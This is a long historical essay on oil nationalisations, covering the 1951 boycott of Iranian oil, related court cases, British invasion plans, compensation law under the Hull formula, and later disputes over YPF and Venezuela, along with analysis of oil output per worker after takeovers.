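Meanwhile, Anglo-Iranian found other work for its ships and other sources of oil. Its chairman, Sir William Fraser, told shareholders that over 90 per cent of its fleet of more than 300 tankers was trading again within a month of the last calls at Abadan (statement reprinted in Norouzi, 2025, *First Full Statement On Situation In Iran*). By late 1951, he said, the company was getting crude from Kuwait, Iraq, Qatar and Britain at about 20 million tons a year, almost double the 1950 figure. He expected to pay the usual dividend.

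Fraser wanted to reassure the shareholders, but the CIA had reached a similar conclusion before the crisis. In *The Importance of Iranian and Middle East Oil to Western Europe*, dated 8 January 1951, it judged that other countries could easily replace Iran's crude. Replacing the refinery would be harder, because other plants would need at least six months to adjust. Buying the oil elsewhere would cost Europe about $700 million a year in scarce dollars.

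Anglo-Iranian could not have replaced the lost Iranian oil on its own. The extra 10 million tons of crude was less than a third of what Iran had been producing, and the company bought much of the rest from American firms. Committees of oil companies, set up under the British and American governments, decided how to share the available supplies. Middle Eastern output grew by around 10 per cent a year from 1951 to 1953, even with almost no oil coming from Iran.

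### The *Rose Mary* and other cargoes

Iran offered its oil to anyone who would send a ship, and Anglo-Iranian warned buyers that it would sue them for dealing in stolen property. Count Ettore della Zonca, an Italian businessman who had bought half a million tons of expropriated Mexican oil in 1938, ignored the warning. He signed a ten-year agreement to barter Italian manufactured goods for Iranian oil, then chartered a small tanker, the *Rose Mary*.

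In June 1952, according to TIME, the ship was approaching Aden, a British colony, with 780 tons of oil. The British had complained to the Italian government without success, but had then persuaded the ship's owner to give way. The owner radioed the captain to put in at Aden, while della Zonca radioed him not to. The captain obeyed the owner.

The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament that when the captain refused to hand over the cargo, Anglo-Iranian obtained a court order that kept it in the port (Hansard, 1952).

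The Royal Navy probably did not seize the ship, although Jefroudi writes that it did. Eden later told Parliament that he did not think the navy had arrested it (Hansard, 1953). According to the lawyer Ziegel, who later wrote about the case, the judge in Aden found that the ship had entered the harbour of its own accord, though that description leaves out the pressure on the owner.

On 9 January 1953 the Aden court ruled for the company. It held that the nationalisation did not make Iran the legal owner, because Iran had taken the property without compensation, contrary to international law. Iran therefore had no right to sell the oil, and della Zonca's side had no right to keep it. The ruling covered very little oil, but it gave other shipowners a reason to avoid British ports.

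Anglo-Iranian did worse in courts outside British territory. In March 1953 a court in Venice refused to impound the cargo of another tanker, the *Miriella*. Eden pointed out in Hansard (1953) that the judges had not decided who owned the oil, a question for a separate case in Rome.

In April the Japanese company Idemitsu sent its own tanker, the *Nissho Maru*, to Abadan and brought home about 18,000 tons of petrol and light oil. In the High Court of Tokyo case *Anglo-Iranian Oil Company v Idemitsu Kosan Kabushiki Kaisha* (1953), Anglo-Iranian made the same argument as in Aden. Idemitsu replied that Iran's law provided money for compensation and that Britain had also nationalised several industries. The Japanese courts let Idemitsu keep the cargo.

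That was the largest breach of the boycott, yet it amounted to less than five hours of Iran's normal oil production. More buyers might have followed Idemitsu, but a coup removed Mossadegh in August 1953, so nobody knows how much longer the boycott would have held.

### Did Anglo-Iranian misjudge the dispute?

Anglo-Iranian had chances to settle before Iran nationalised. During the 1949 talks, even the British government urged it to be more generous to the finance minister, Abbasqoli Golsha'ian. *The Oil Issue in Iran* (Painter and Brew, 2023) reports that Fraser dismissed the minister as "nothing but a trader" whom the company could buy off. The company refused an equal split of profits, rejected most of Iran's non-financial demands, and kept a concession that ran until 1993. The company and the British Foreign Office assumed that the shah would force the agreement through parliament.

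Anglo-Iranian also had a financial reason to resist an equal profit split. American tax rules later made such a split fairly cheap for Aramco, but British law gave no credit for taxes paid to foreign governments, so it would have cost Anglo-Iranian more. The company's negotiator, Neville Gass, also objected that an equal split would give Iran a claim on profits earned in Kuwait and Iraq.

These reasons explain the company's reluctance better than its confidence. In early 1950 the shah's court minister, Hossein Ala, warned the American State Department that Iran might have to nationalise unless the terms improved quickly. At first, Anglo-Iranian discounted the threat. While parliament was considering the agreement that year, the company dismissed 800 workers and cut back its housing projects, setting off protests. It also rejected an alternative proposal from Max Thornburg, an American adviser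 to the Iranian government.

The company changed its position in January 1951, after Aramco had agreed an equal profit split with Saudi Arabia. According to Fraser's statement, the company offered Razmara talks on similar terms, with an advance of £5 million and a further £2 million a month. Razmara kept the offer secret, and the public learned of it only after Mossadegh had formally proposed nationalisation. In June the company offered £10 million at once and £3 million a month. By Fraser's account, the Iranian delegates rejected this after half an hour.

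Fraser maintained that the 1949 terms were the best available in the Middle East at the time. They may have been, but Iranians were comparing them with Venezuela's. Even the company's commissioned official history called the 1949 offer "too little too late", as Jefroudi notes.

American officials blamed the company as well. *Honchos Air Iran Oil Concerns With State Dept* (Norouzi, 2021) reprints a State Department memorandum of an October 1951 meeting, which refers to the company's "shortsightedness". But the heads of five American oil companies, who were at the meeting, opposed a generous settlement. One view in the group was that losing Iran would be better than giving it terms that other host governments would then demand. By then, Anglo-Iranian's refusal to concede much was in the interest of every company with a concession to protect.

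### The 1954 consortium

After the coup the companies negotiated their return with a new Iranian government, which approved an agreement in October 1954. A consortium of foreign companies took over the running of the oilfields and the refinery:

| Member | Share |
|---|---|
| Anglo-Iranian, which soon became BP | 40 per cent |
| American companies | 40 per cent |
| Royal Dutch/Shell | 14 per cent |
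| Compagnie Française des Pétroles | 6 per cent |

Iran remained the formal owner of the industry and received half of the profits, an equal split that Anglo-Iranian had refused in 1949. Anglo-Iranian lost 60 per cent of a business it had once run alone. The boycott served the American companies better, since they had held no share in Iranian production before it.

Foreign managers returned in much smaller numbers, with 510 foreign staff in 1957, but they took back many of the senior jobs. Iranians held seven of the top fifteen oilfield posts in 1955 and only two by 1958. The historian Ervand Abrahamian, whom Jefroudi cites, considers Iran's formal ownership "window dressing".

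### What a boycott needs

Iran had a working refinery, trained workers and plenty of oil, but it could not sell the oil. Three conditions made this possible, and they can be checked for an AI lab as well as an oilfield.

A boycott like this works only if there are few sellers and they act together. American and British companies owned 98 per cent of Middle Eastern crude production in 1950–51, according to CIA figures, so a refiner that bought from Iran risked offending the firms that supplied nearly all the region's other crude. These companies were also used to co-operating. *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East* describes how the part-owners of Iraq's oil company agreed in 1928 not to compete with one another across the former Ottoman Empire.

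The companies must also control transport. Crude oil is worth little to a country that cannot ship it, and Iran had no tanker fleet to replace Anglo-Iranian's. Instead, it could charter small ships like the *Rose Mary*, whose owners were easy to frighten, or sell oil overland, as in its contract to supply Afghanistan with 30,000 tons.

Finally, a boycott works only if other producers have spare capacity. If Kuwait and Iraq had been unable to pump more in 1951, European customers would have faced shortages and pressed for a deal with Iran. The CIA estimated that losing all Middle Eastern oil would force the non-Soviet world to cut its consumption by about 10 per cent, with rationing even in the United States. The companies could therefore boycott one country in the region but not all of them at once.

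Mexico only partly met these conditions. It had a domestic market, and Germany and Italy were willing to deal with it regardless of what the big companies thought.

### Libya, Algeria and Iraq, 1970–73

By the early 1970s all three conditions were weaker than in 1951. Libya had set out to weaken the first by favouring smaller "independent" companies. In Sampson's *The Seven Sisters*, a history of the big oil companies, the former Libyan petroleum minister Fuad Kabazi explains that the independents had few interests elsewhere in the Eastern Hemisphere, so they were eager to find Libyan oil quickly.

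This also made them easier to threaten. In 1970 Libya ordered one of them, Occidental, to cut its output. Occidental had almost no other crude for its European customers, whereas Anglo-Iranian had been able to wait in 1951 because it had oil in Kuwait. Jersey Standard would not supply Occidental cheaply, so that September Occidental agreed to a higher price and a higher tax rate. The other companies soon had to accept similar terms.

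There were also more buyers for nationalised oil. After Libya seized BP's interests in December 1971, BP again claimed the cargoes as its own property, but Libya sold oil to the Soviet Union and eastern Europe. French companies tried to discourage buyers of Algerian oil in 1971, then settled with Algeria before the end of the year.

When Iraq nationalised the Iraq Petroleum Company in June 1972, one of its owners made a separate deal. The Compagnie Française des Pétroles, which had owned 23.75 per cent of the company since 1928, arranged to go on buying its share of the oil. The remaining owners settled early the next year.

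All three countries had more trained people than before, so they depended less on foreign staff. This probably mattered less than the change in the market, because Iranians had kept their industry in working order in 1951–54 and the boycott had still succeeded.

Oil supply was also much tighter. Anglo-Iranian had bought most of its extra oil in 1951 from American companies, but American production peaked in 1970, and little spare capacity remained. The closure of the Suez Canal in 1967 had made Libyan oil especially valuable, because it could reach Europe without going around Africa.

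The Arab embargo of 1973–74 showed how hard it had become to replace lost oil. Sampson reports that American imports of Arab oil fell from 1.2 million barrels a day to 18,000, while imports from Iran, which had not joined the embargo, rose by only 200,000. This small increase does not prove that Iran had no more oil to sell, because the companies also had to supply customers in other countries. But the United States, the main source of emergency oil in 1951, was now short itself.

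## What did the companies' home governments do, and were the owners paid?

The oil companies' boycotts worked best when their home governments supported them. Britain planned an invasion of Iran in 1951 to support Anglo-Iranian, and two years later it helped overthrow the country's prime minister. The United States put much milder pressure on Mexico after 1938, and in the 1970s neither Britain nor the United States seriously tried to reverse the takeovers. Most owners received some compensation, though often years later.

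### Britain plans an invasion

Britain had a lot to lose in Iran. The government owned half of Anglo-Iranian and took about 30 per cent of the company's £170 million profit in 1950 as tax. The Foreign Office historian Rohan Butler, in *Britain and the Abadan Crisis, 1950-51*, called Abadan the greatest single British investment overseas.

On 20 March 1951, six weeks before the nationalisation law took effect, the foreign secretary, Herbert Morrison, asked the Chiefs of Staff what the armed forces could do. Speller (2003), in *A Splutter of Musketry?*, reconstructs their answers from files that Britain released only in 2002. The army had more than 400,000 soldiers, but they were committed in Germany, Korea and Malaya or busy training conscripts, and Britain had lost the Indian Army in 1947.

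The plans ranged from Midget, an evacuation of British staff, to Plan Y, a seizure of both the refinery and the oilfields. Plan Y required more than a division of troops, 25 troopships and 35 freighters. The first wave would take six to eight weeks to reach Abadan, and the full force would need four months. The chiefs doubted that an occupation would produce any oil, because the industry depended on its 70,000 Iranian workers. They thought that denying Iran tankers and customers might achieve just as much.

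By 20 July a smaller plan, Buccaneer, was ready, and Morrison told the Cabinet that Britain could now take and hold Abadan island and run the refinery on imported crude. But on 12 July the Cabinet had decided to use force only to protect British lives, and Iranian troops were keeping order well enough that nobody needed rescuing. Morrison tried again on 27 September, after Iran had ordered the last staff out, and his colleagues overruled him. On 3 October the cruiser HMS *Mauritius* took the staff away, as Beck (2006) recounts in *The Lessons of Abadan and Suez for British Foreign Policymakers*.

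The prime minister, Clement Attlee, said he held back because the United States opposed an attack, Britain would be isolated at the United Nations, and an invasion might unite Iranians behind their government. The Attorney General had advised in May that Britain had "no right at all" to use force without the UN's approval. Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, thought "a splutter of musketry" would settle the matter. Speller argues that the real difficulty was speed, because the forces were ready only after political conditions had turned against using them. Even a quick success would have left Britain with a refinery and very few people to run it.

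### Sanctions, judges and a coup

Morrison had sent Attlee a list of other options on 5 May. Britain could freeze Iran's sterling balances of about £25 million and stop converting Iran's pounds into dollars for essential imports. It could also demand arbitration under the 1933 concession, or go to the International Court of Justice or the UN Security Council. The government tried most of these. In September it ended the dollar conversions and stopped exports of scarce goods such as sugar and steel.

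The International Court at first seemed to help, voting 10 to 2 on 5 July 1951 for an interim order asking Iran to restore the earlier position, according to *American Foreign Policy in Growth and Action*. Iran ignored the order. In July 1952 the court decided by 9 votes to 5 that it had no authority over the case. Iran had accepted the court's jurisdiction only for disputes about treaties, and the judges held that the 1933 concession was a contract between a government and a company. Britain was not a party to it, although it owned half the company. The Security Council had put off its own debate until the court ruled.

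Britain then sought to remove Mossadegh but could not do it alone. President Truman's administration would not take part in a coup, and in October 1952 Iran broke off relations with Britain, closing the embassy that British intelligence had worked from. Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, took office in January 1953 and agreed to the plan, largely because he feared that Iran's communist Tudeh party would gain power. The CIA and Britain's MI6 organised the operation that brought Mossadegh down that August. Iranian officers and crowds carried it out, and historians still argue over how much the foreign agencies contributed.

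### Rohan Butler's post-mortem

In 1957 the cabinet secretary, Sir Norman Brook, suggested that government departments write histories of their important decisions so that officials could learn from them. The Foreign Office chose Abadan as its pilot project and gave the work to Butler, who finished it in 1962. The office printed only a hundred copies of the 324-page report. Foreign Office historians published it in 2022, as they explain in *What the Butler saw* (2022).

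Butler thought that by the end only military force could have kept Britain in Abadan, but he did not think the outcome had been inevitable. The British government had no plan for nationalisation when it came. The embassy in Tehran had few reliable local contacts and understood the nationalist movement poorly. Ministers mostly reacted to what Iran did. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary until March 1951, was ill for long periods, and Butler considered his successor, Morrison, inadequate. Paperwork was also slow. The head of the responsible department did not see the ambassador's dispatch of 31 December 1950 until 24 January.

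Butler also blamed Washington, whose lack of support helped Iran play the two allies off against each other. Butler thought Britain should have used its importance in the Cold War to make the Americans put pressure on Iran. Lord Strang, who had been the Foreign Office's top official during the crisis, broadly agreed, but complained that Butler was "hard to satisfy", because the report condemned concessions as retreats and refusals as failures to negotiate.

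The Foreign Office withheld some files from Butler, probably including the intelligence ones, so the report hardly mentions the 1953 coup. Butler also had no access to the records of the Treasury, the company or the American and Iranian governments. The report is therefore strongest on how the Foreign Office worked, and weaker on whether a different policy would have saved the concession.

Within days of the evacuation, Egypt renounced its 1936 treaty with Britain and unrest broke out around the Suez Canal. Butler traced both directly to Abadan. Britain's defence minister, Emanuel Shinwell, had warned in May 1951 that if Iran got away with nationalising its oil, someone might next try to nationalise the canal. Egypt did so in 1956, and the British and French invasion that followed failed, chiefly because the United States opposed it.

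### Washington and Mexican silver

The United States objected more to Mexico's failure to pay than to the takeover itself. Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, accepted that Mexico could expropriate the companies if it compensated them. On 26 March 1938 he sent a note announcing that the US Treasury would stop buying Mexican silver.

The effect of this is disputed. According to the U.S. State Department, the ambassador in Mexico City asked the Mexicans to treat the note as undelivered, and Treasury opposition made Hull back down. Maurer, in *The Empire Struck Back*, thinks the sanction did real damage. The Mexican government had earned 24 per cent of its revenue from silver in 1936, twice what it got from oil taxes. The Treasury also cut its support price for silver from 45 to 43 cents an ounce. These figures show how exposed Mexico was, but not how much revenue it lost. Hull's allies in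 Congress also proposed bills against Mexico in 1939. Hull made sure they failed, but they were a useful threat during the talks.

Roosevelt did not want to go further, because a harsh response might push Mexico towards Germany and Italy. The companies made very large demands for more than two years. Washington supported the companies until war began in Europe, then pressed them to settle. In 1941 the two governments agreed that two experts, the American Morris Cooke and the Mexican Manuel Zevada, would set the price.

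Britain took a harder line and waited longer for a settlement. Its boycott of Mexican oil had raised demand for oil from Venezuela and Iran, and both governments would have objected if Britain had lifted it. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, complained in January 1941 of "giving the Shah and Venezuela a veto" over British policy. Mexico settled with Mexican Eagle, the Shell subsidiary, after the war, when Mexico wanted $150 million in American credits and Washington signalled that it had to settle the British claim first.

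### The same worry in Mexico and Iran

Washington put its contest with a rival power ahead of oil companies' property in both Mexico and Iran. In 1938 it treated Mexico gently to keep it away from the Axis. In 1951 it restrained Britain because American officials feared that an invasion of Iran would give the Soviet Union an excuse to enter the north of the country. Speller records that they would have supported force only against a communist seizure of power. By 1953 the new administration thought such a seizure was a serious risk, so a similar fear became a reason to remove Mossadegh.

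No American company had lost property in Iran in 1951, so Washington had no claims to press, and American firms gained a share of the consortium after the coup. But the companies' interests alone would not explain why the United States treated Mexico more gently than Iran, since only Mexico had taken American property.

### Why governments put up with the takeovers of the 1970s

By the 1970s force was much harder to use. Suez had shown Britain the risk of acting against American wishes, and it withdrew its forces from the Persian Gulf at the end of 1971. The United States was still fighting in Vietnam. Economic threats had also become ineffective. A 1962 law, the Hickenlooper amendment, required the president to cut off aid to countries that seized American property without compensation, but Saudi Arabia and Kuwait hardly needed American aid.

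Many of the host governments were also friendly to the West. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Venezuela and the shah's Iran took over their industries in stages or by negotiation, and generally went on selling oil to the same companies. Because spare supplies were so short, Western governments cared more about keeping that oil flowing than about who owned the wells. American officials discussed seizing Gulf oilfields during the Arab embargo of 1973–74, but to restore supply rather than to recover the companies' property.

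These changes happened together, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. The companies' attitude probably made it easier for their governments to accept the nationalisations, because a company that could still buy the crude had less reason to ask its government to confront the nationalising state. Governments also agreed less and less about what international law required.

### What does a government owe the owners?

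The best-known rule on compensation comes from US Secretary of State Cordell Hull, although the dispute that produced it was about farms. On 21 July 1938 Hull complained to the Mexican ambassador that Mexico had taken land from American citizens without "adequate, effective and prompt compensation" (State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Mexican Ambassador (Castillo Nájera)*, 1938). Lawyers usually call "prompt, adequate and effective" payment the Hull formula. On the usual reading, a government should pay the full value without long delay, in money that the owner can take out of the country and spend.

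Hull did not deny Mexico's right to expropriate, and noted that the United States also took land for dams and housing. He objected to Mexico taking property first and paying whenever its budget allowed. "The taking of property without compensation is not expropriation," Hull wrote. "It is confiscation." Mexico answered that international law did not require immediate payment for a general land reform.

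Hull also accepted that a government's treatment of its own citizens was a domestic matter. The formula therefore protects only foreign owners, and a company whose own government takes it over must rely on that country's law.

Newly independent states wanted a looser rule. In December 1962 the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 1803, on countries' sovereignty over their natural resources, by 87 votes to 2. It called for "appropriate" compensation, under both the host state's rules and international law. The United States voted in favour and said it took "appropriate" to mean Hull's standard, while other governments read the word as permission to pay less.

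The Assembly went further in 1974 with the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which let the host state decide compensation according to its own laws and whatever circumstances it thought relevant. It passed by 120 votes to 6, with the United States, Britain and West Germany among those against.

The disagreement came before an arbitrator after Libya nationalised the concessions of Texaco and Standard Oil of California in 1973 and 1974. In 1977 the arbitrator, the French lawyer René-Jean Dupuy, held that Resolution 1803 reflected existing law because rich and poor countries had both voted for it. He gave the 1974 charter less weight because the main capital-exporting countries had rejected it.

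### Three ways to value an oil company

Even governments that agree to pay the full value can disagree widely about the amount, because there are several ways to measure it. Book value is what the company originally spent on its equipment, less an allowance for wear. Replacement cost is what it would cost to build the same equipment today, again allowing for wear. A valuation based on future profits is an estimate of what the company would have earned if it had kept the concession, regardless of what the equipment cost.

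Suppose a company spent 100 on wells and a refinery that are now half worn out. Building costs have since risen by 80 per cent. The company earns 40 a year after tax, and its concession has twenty years left.

| Method | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Book value | half of 100 | 50 |
| Replacement cost | half of 180 | 90 |
| Future profits, discounted at 20 per cent a year | 40 a year for 20 years | 195 |
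| Future profits, discounted at 10 per cent a year | 40 a year for 20 years | 341 |

The discount applies because money due later is worth less than money now. At 10 per cent, a profit of 40 counts as 36 if it comes next year and as 6 if it comes in the twentieth year.

The highest figure is almost seven times the lowest, although everyone agrees on the facts. Most of the gap comes from whether the figure includes the value of the oil. A host government can argue that it owes the company only for the equipment, because the oil belongs to the nation. The company can answer that it bought the right to produce that oil for twenty more years and took the risk of finding none.

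The discount rate is also disputed. Investors use a higher rate in risky countries, partly because their assets might be expropriated. If a tribunal includes that risk in the rate, a government owes less because it was likely to seize the company. If the tribunal leaves the risk out, the owner may receive more than any buyer would have paid.

The same gap appeared in another Libyan case, in which the Libyan American Oil Company claimed about $14 million for its equipment and more than $180 million for lost profits. In 1977 the arbitrator awarded the full amount for the equipment but only $66 million for the lost concession, calling this "equitable compensation". In negotiated takeovers the two sides often compromised on "updated" book value, which adjusts the original cost for inflation. The Gulf states' 1972 participation agreement used this method.

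### What the owners received in Mexico, Iran and Libya

Cooke and Zevada valued the American oil property in Mexico at $23,995,991 in April 1942, including $18,391,641 for Standard Oil of New Jersey. With interest, the payments totalled roughly $29 million. Time's *Gram of Flesh* called Mexico the winner, "hands down". Sinclair had settled separately in 1940 for a deal worth about $13 million, including $5 million from the discount on its oil.

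Maurer disagrees with *Time* about who won. Standard Oil had paid $19.2 million in 1938 dollars for its Mexican business, most of it in 1932. The fields declined afterwards, and the subsidiary usually lost money. On that evidence, the company got back roughly what it had paid, even though the business was worth less by then.

Mexican Eagle seems to have done even better. Its settlement was $81.5 million, and with interest Mexico paid $132.8 million by 1962. Maurer estimates that those payments were worth $43.6 million in 1938, after adjusting for the delay and inflation. The stock market had valued the whole company at $12.2 million in 1936, and its books showed assets of $16.5 million. The historian Lorenzo Meyer thought Mexico had paid only a third of the property's value, but that value included the oil in the ground.

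Maurer's comparison uses the 1936 share price, which probably understates what Mexico took. In 1937 Mexican Eagle gained the right to drill the federal land in Poza Rica, 41 per cent of the field, in return for a 35 per cent royalty, and the 1936 price could not fully reflect that agreement. Still, it seems unlikely that the company was badly underpaid, since the payments were worth more than three times the market price.

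In the Iranian settlement, most of the money came from other oil companies. The firms that took the remaining 60 per cent of the consortium agreed to pay Anglo-Iranian £214 million over time, a Foreign Office minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1954). Iran was to pay £25 million, about a tenth of the total.

*The Ambassador in Iran (Henderson) to the Department of State* (Henderson, 1954), a telegram from the American ambassador, gives the terms. After weighing their claims against each other, the two sides found that Iran owed Anglo-Iranian £76 million. They took off £51 million for the higher royalties Iran would have received under the rejected agreement of 1949. Iran would pay the remaining £25 million in ten yearly instalments from 1957, without interest. Discounted at 5 per cent a year, those instalments were worth about £18 million in 1954. Iran could also pay by reducing the tax bill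 of Anglo-Iranian's new local company.

The company did not ask Iran for its lost future profits because it was already getting 40 per cent of the consortium and payments from the other firms, according to the joint statement reprinted in the Mossadegh Project's *Agreement Reached with AIOC*. If 60 per cent was worth £214 million, the 40 per cent it kept was worth about £143 million. The company's shares rose from £5 after the evacuation in October 1951 to a record £18 in November 1954.

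Libya refused to take part in the arbitration with Texaco and Standard Oil of California. Dupuy ordered it to give the concessions back, but it never did. Libya settled with both companies later in 1977, agreeing to supply them with $152 million worth of crude oil over fifteen months. Like Sinclair and Anglo-Iranian, the companies received much of their compensation as oil or access to it, which an oil state could provide even when it was short of cash.

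### Argentina's YPF

In the 1930s the oil companies got little help from the courts against Mexico and had to rely on diplomats. Many countries have since signed investment treaties that let a company take a host state to arbitration. American law now also allows more lawsuits over foreign governments' commercial acts. Companies now win some very large sums, but collecting them can be difficult.

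In 2012 Argentina took 51 per cent of YPF, its largest oil company, from the Spanish firm Repsol. Repsol asked for about $10.5 billion and in 2014 accepted $5 billion in Argentine government bonds. Argentina made no offer to the other shareholders, although YPF's bylaws required anyone taking control of the company to offer to buy their shares. Two groups of them sued in New York with money from Burford Capital, which pays for lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds.

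In 2023 Judge Loretta Preska ordered Argentina to pay the shareholders $16.1 billion. Argentina had argued for no more than about $4.9 billion. An appeals court reversed the judgment in March 2026 and later refused to rehear the case, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To Rehear $16B YPF Argentina Ruling*. Punto Biz's *Juicio YPF* (2026) reports that on 30 September, the last possible day, the shareholders asked the US Supreme Court to intervene, and that they also began a new claim at ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre. In October Preska cancelled the 2023 judgment and closed the case in her court, according to MercoPress' *Argentina awaits the Supreme Court after the YPF case is closed* (2026). More than fourteen years after the takeover, the shareholders had collected nothing.

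Repsol had given up more than half of its claim, but it was paid within two years.

### ConocoPhillips and Venezuela

In 2007 the American company ConocoPhillips refused Venezuela's new terms, and the government took its stakes in three oil projects. In 2018 arbitrators at the International Chamber of Commerce ordered the state oil company, PDVSA, to pay ConocoPhillips about $2 billion for breaking its contracts. In 2019 an ICSID tribunal ordered Venezuela itself to pay the company about $8.7 billion plus interest for unlawful expropriation. In January 2025 Venezuela lost its bid to annul the ICSID award.

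ConocoPhillips collected part of the smaller award by targeting property outside Venezuela. In May 2018 it obtained court orders against PDVSA's storage terminals and oil cargoes in the Dutch Caribbean, which disrupted Venezuelan exports. That August PDVSA agreed to pay the full $2 billion in instalments, but it defaulted in 2019 after paying a little under $800 million. By the end of 2025 ConocoPhillips had received no payment on the larger award.

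The most valuable Venezuelan property within reach of American courts was Citgo, a US refining company owned by PDVSA. In November 2025 a Delaware judge approved the sale of Citgo's parent company for about $5.9 billion. Creditors had registered claims of roughly three times that amount, and the sale still needed a licence from the US Treasury. ConocoPhillips's larger claim was far down the order of payment.

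### Venezuela after January 2026

In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Washington began to control the sale of the country's oil. The expropriated companies' home government now held the money, but President Trump signed an order protecting it from creditors' claims. At a White House meeting that month, the head of ConocoPhillips said that Venezuela owed the company about $12 billion. Trump told the executives that the United States would not be looking at what companies had lost in the past.

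Venezuelan sales, mostly of crude, brought in $12.26 billion, almost exactly the amount ConocoPhillips said it was owed. Naharnet's *US returns over $12 bn in oil proceeds to Venezuela* (2026) reports that a KPMG audit found almost 99 per cent of the money had gone back to Venezuela. On 30 September the account managed by the US Treasury held only $168.6 million, far too little to pay the old awards.

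The awards still had legal force. In June a US appeals court upheld one of more than $100 million for a Barbadian oilfield investor, though one of the three judges dissented at length, according to Law360's *Split DC Circ. Backs Venezuela's $108M Arbitration Order*. So US judges would still confirm what Venezuela owed, but the president kept Venezuela's main source of income out of creditors' reach.

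Washington offered the companies new business instead. Venezuela changed its oil law in January, and by the start of September the US government had agreed with the interim authorities to take majority control of about 65 billion barrels of reserves (Mishra, 2026, *US secures access for majority control of 65bbbl of Venezuelan oil*). American companies dominated the deals that followed (Euronews, 2026, *US energy firms dominate Venezuela oil deals worth billions of dollars*). This resembles the Iranian settlement of 1954, in which Anglo-Iranian recovered far more from its new share of the oil than from Iran's compensation.

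A company can recover its losses this way only if it trusts the host government again. Venezuela took Exxon's property in the 1970s and again in 2007, and in January Exxon's chief executive called the country "uninvestable". According to *Venezuela Reopened Its Oil Fields, and Exxon Has Still Not Said Yes* (Lopez, 2026), the company was reportedly in talks by mid-September but had not agreed to return, and American sanctions were still in place.

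## What happened to output and skills after a takeover?

Some governments kept oil flowing far better than others after taking over the industry. Saudi Arabia's production rose by 167 per cent between 1970 and 1980, the decade in which the state bought Aramco. Venezuela nationalised in 1975, and its production fell by more than 40 per cent over the same decade.

Both figures come from Çakır Melek, who tried to measure what countries lost by nationalising. She attributes the difference mainly to the departure of foreigners from some countries. They had held most of the skilled jobs before the takeovers.

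### Barrels per worker

Çakır Melek divided each country's oil production by its number of oil workers, then divided the result by the same figure for the United States. The second step helps to remove the effects of industry-wide changes, such as better drilling equipment. She set the value in the year of the takeover to 100 and averaged the five years on either side.

| Country | Year of takeover | Average before | Average after | Fall |
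|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 1967 | 37.8 | 26.6 | 30 per cent |
| Colombia | 1974 | 194.4 | 77.5 | 60 per cent |
| Peru | 1985 | 158.5 | 74.5 | 53 per cent |
| Venezuela | 1975 | 130.9 | 86.4 | 34 per cent |

Both of Algeria's averages are far below 100 because its output per worker was unusually high in 1967. Production had been growing while the workforce shrank. The last column shows the fall between the two averages, so the 1967 peak doesn't affect it.

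Foreigners made up 53 per cent of Algeria's oil workers in 1962 and 5 per cent in 1971. The number of foreign technicians and supervisors fell from 2,590 to 431, but the number of foreign managers and engineers fell only from 562 to 381. The number of Algerian managers and engineers rose from 9 to 970.

The total workforce grew from about 6,500 in 1966 to 16,600 in 1971. Algeria would have had to pump two and a half times as much oil to keep output per worker steady, but its production rose only slightly. Much of the measured decline in output per worker therefore came from hiring rather than lower production. Some of the new staff were presumably still learning the job, which lowers output per worker at first but may raise it later.

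### How good is the measure?

A country's relative score can fall simply because the United States improved. American output per worker fell by about 5 per cent between 1970 and 1975, then rose by around 30 per cent from 1976 to 1985, mostly because companies cut workers in the 1980s. The American gains can't explain Algeria's decline, since its five-year period ended in 1972, and they explain little of the declines in Colombia and Venezuela, whose periods ended in 1979 and 1980.

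Growth in American productivity could explain more of Peru's decline relative to the United States, because Peru's later average covers 1986 to 1990. But even if American productivity was 30 per cent higher in those years than in the five before the takeover, Peru's own output per worker would still have fallen by about 39 per cent.

OPEC's production limits are another possible explanation, because a country that agrees to pump less will produce less per worker however well it runs its fields. But OPEC did not set formal quotas until 1982, and neither Colombia nor Peru was a member. Çakır Melek also points out that total OPEC output rose by more than 14 per cent in the 1970s, and that Indonesia, a member, raised its output by 85 per cent. The limits could explain more of what happened later. By 1985, three years after quotas began, Venezuela's production was 45 per cent of its 1970 level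 and its output per worker was 28 per cent.

A government can also decide on its own to produce less. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new rulers deliberately halved oil exports. A fall in barrels per worker could come from a choice like that or from a loss of skill.

The dates are also a problem, because three of the five years in Algeria's "after" average came before the state's biggest takeover. In 1967 Algeria took only the refining and distribution businesses of Mobil and Esso. French companies, which had held about two-thirds of the exploration area a few years earlier, kept their operations until 1971.

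The sample is also very small. Çakır Melek chose countries in Africa and Latin America for which she could find employment figures, so it includes none of the large Middle Eastern producers. Her comparison of Venezuela with Mexico makes it hard to argue that state ownership alone ruins an oil industry. Pemex, Mexico's oil company, had belonged to the state since 1938, yet in the 1970s Mexico more than quadrupled its production while its oil workforce almost doubled, so output per worker more than doubled. However, Mexico was developing large new fields and Venezuela was not.

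### Venezuela's companies prepare to leave

In Venezuela, the companies had good reason to expect a takeover long before 1975. In 1958, after the fall of a dictatorship, the government raised its share of profits from 50 to 65 per cent by decree and announced that it would grant no more concessions. A 1971 law then provided that the companies' plant and equipment would pass to the state when their concessions ran out.

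The companies responded by investing less. Their capital spending in Venezuela fell by more than 70 per cent between 1958 and 1961, while the industry's spending elsewhere held steady. They drilled 73 wells in search of new fields in 1959 and only one in 1970. But they kept pumping, and from the early 1960s they extracted more oil each year than they added to reserves.

They also sent foreign staff home or stopped replacing them. The foreign share of the oil workforce fell from 12 per cent in 1957 to about 2 per cent by the time of the takeover. In 1970 more than 70 per cent of the foreigners had been to university, while Venezuelans of the same age had spent under three years in school on average.

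Exploration employs many people but produces no oil straight away, so cutting it raises output per worker. Venezuela's average of 130.9 before the takeover was inflated in this way, because the companies had cut exploration and were relying on earlier discoveries. Output per worker did fall later, but from a level that nobody could have kept up for long.

### Çakır Melek's model

To work out how much of the decline these changes could explain, Çakır Melek built a model of oil companies that choose each year how much to pump and how much to explore. The amount of oil available changes according to a simple rule:

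*next year's reserves = this year's reserves − oil pumped + oil found*

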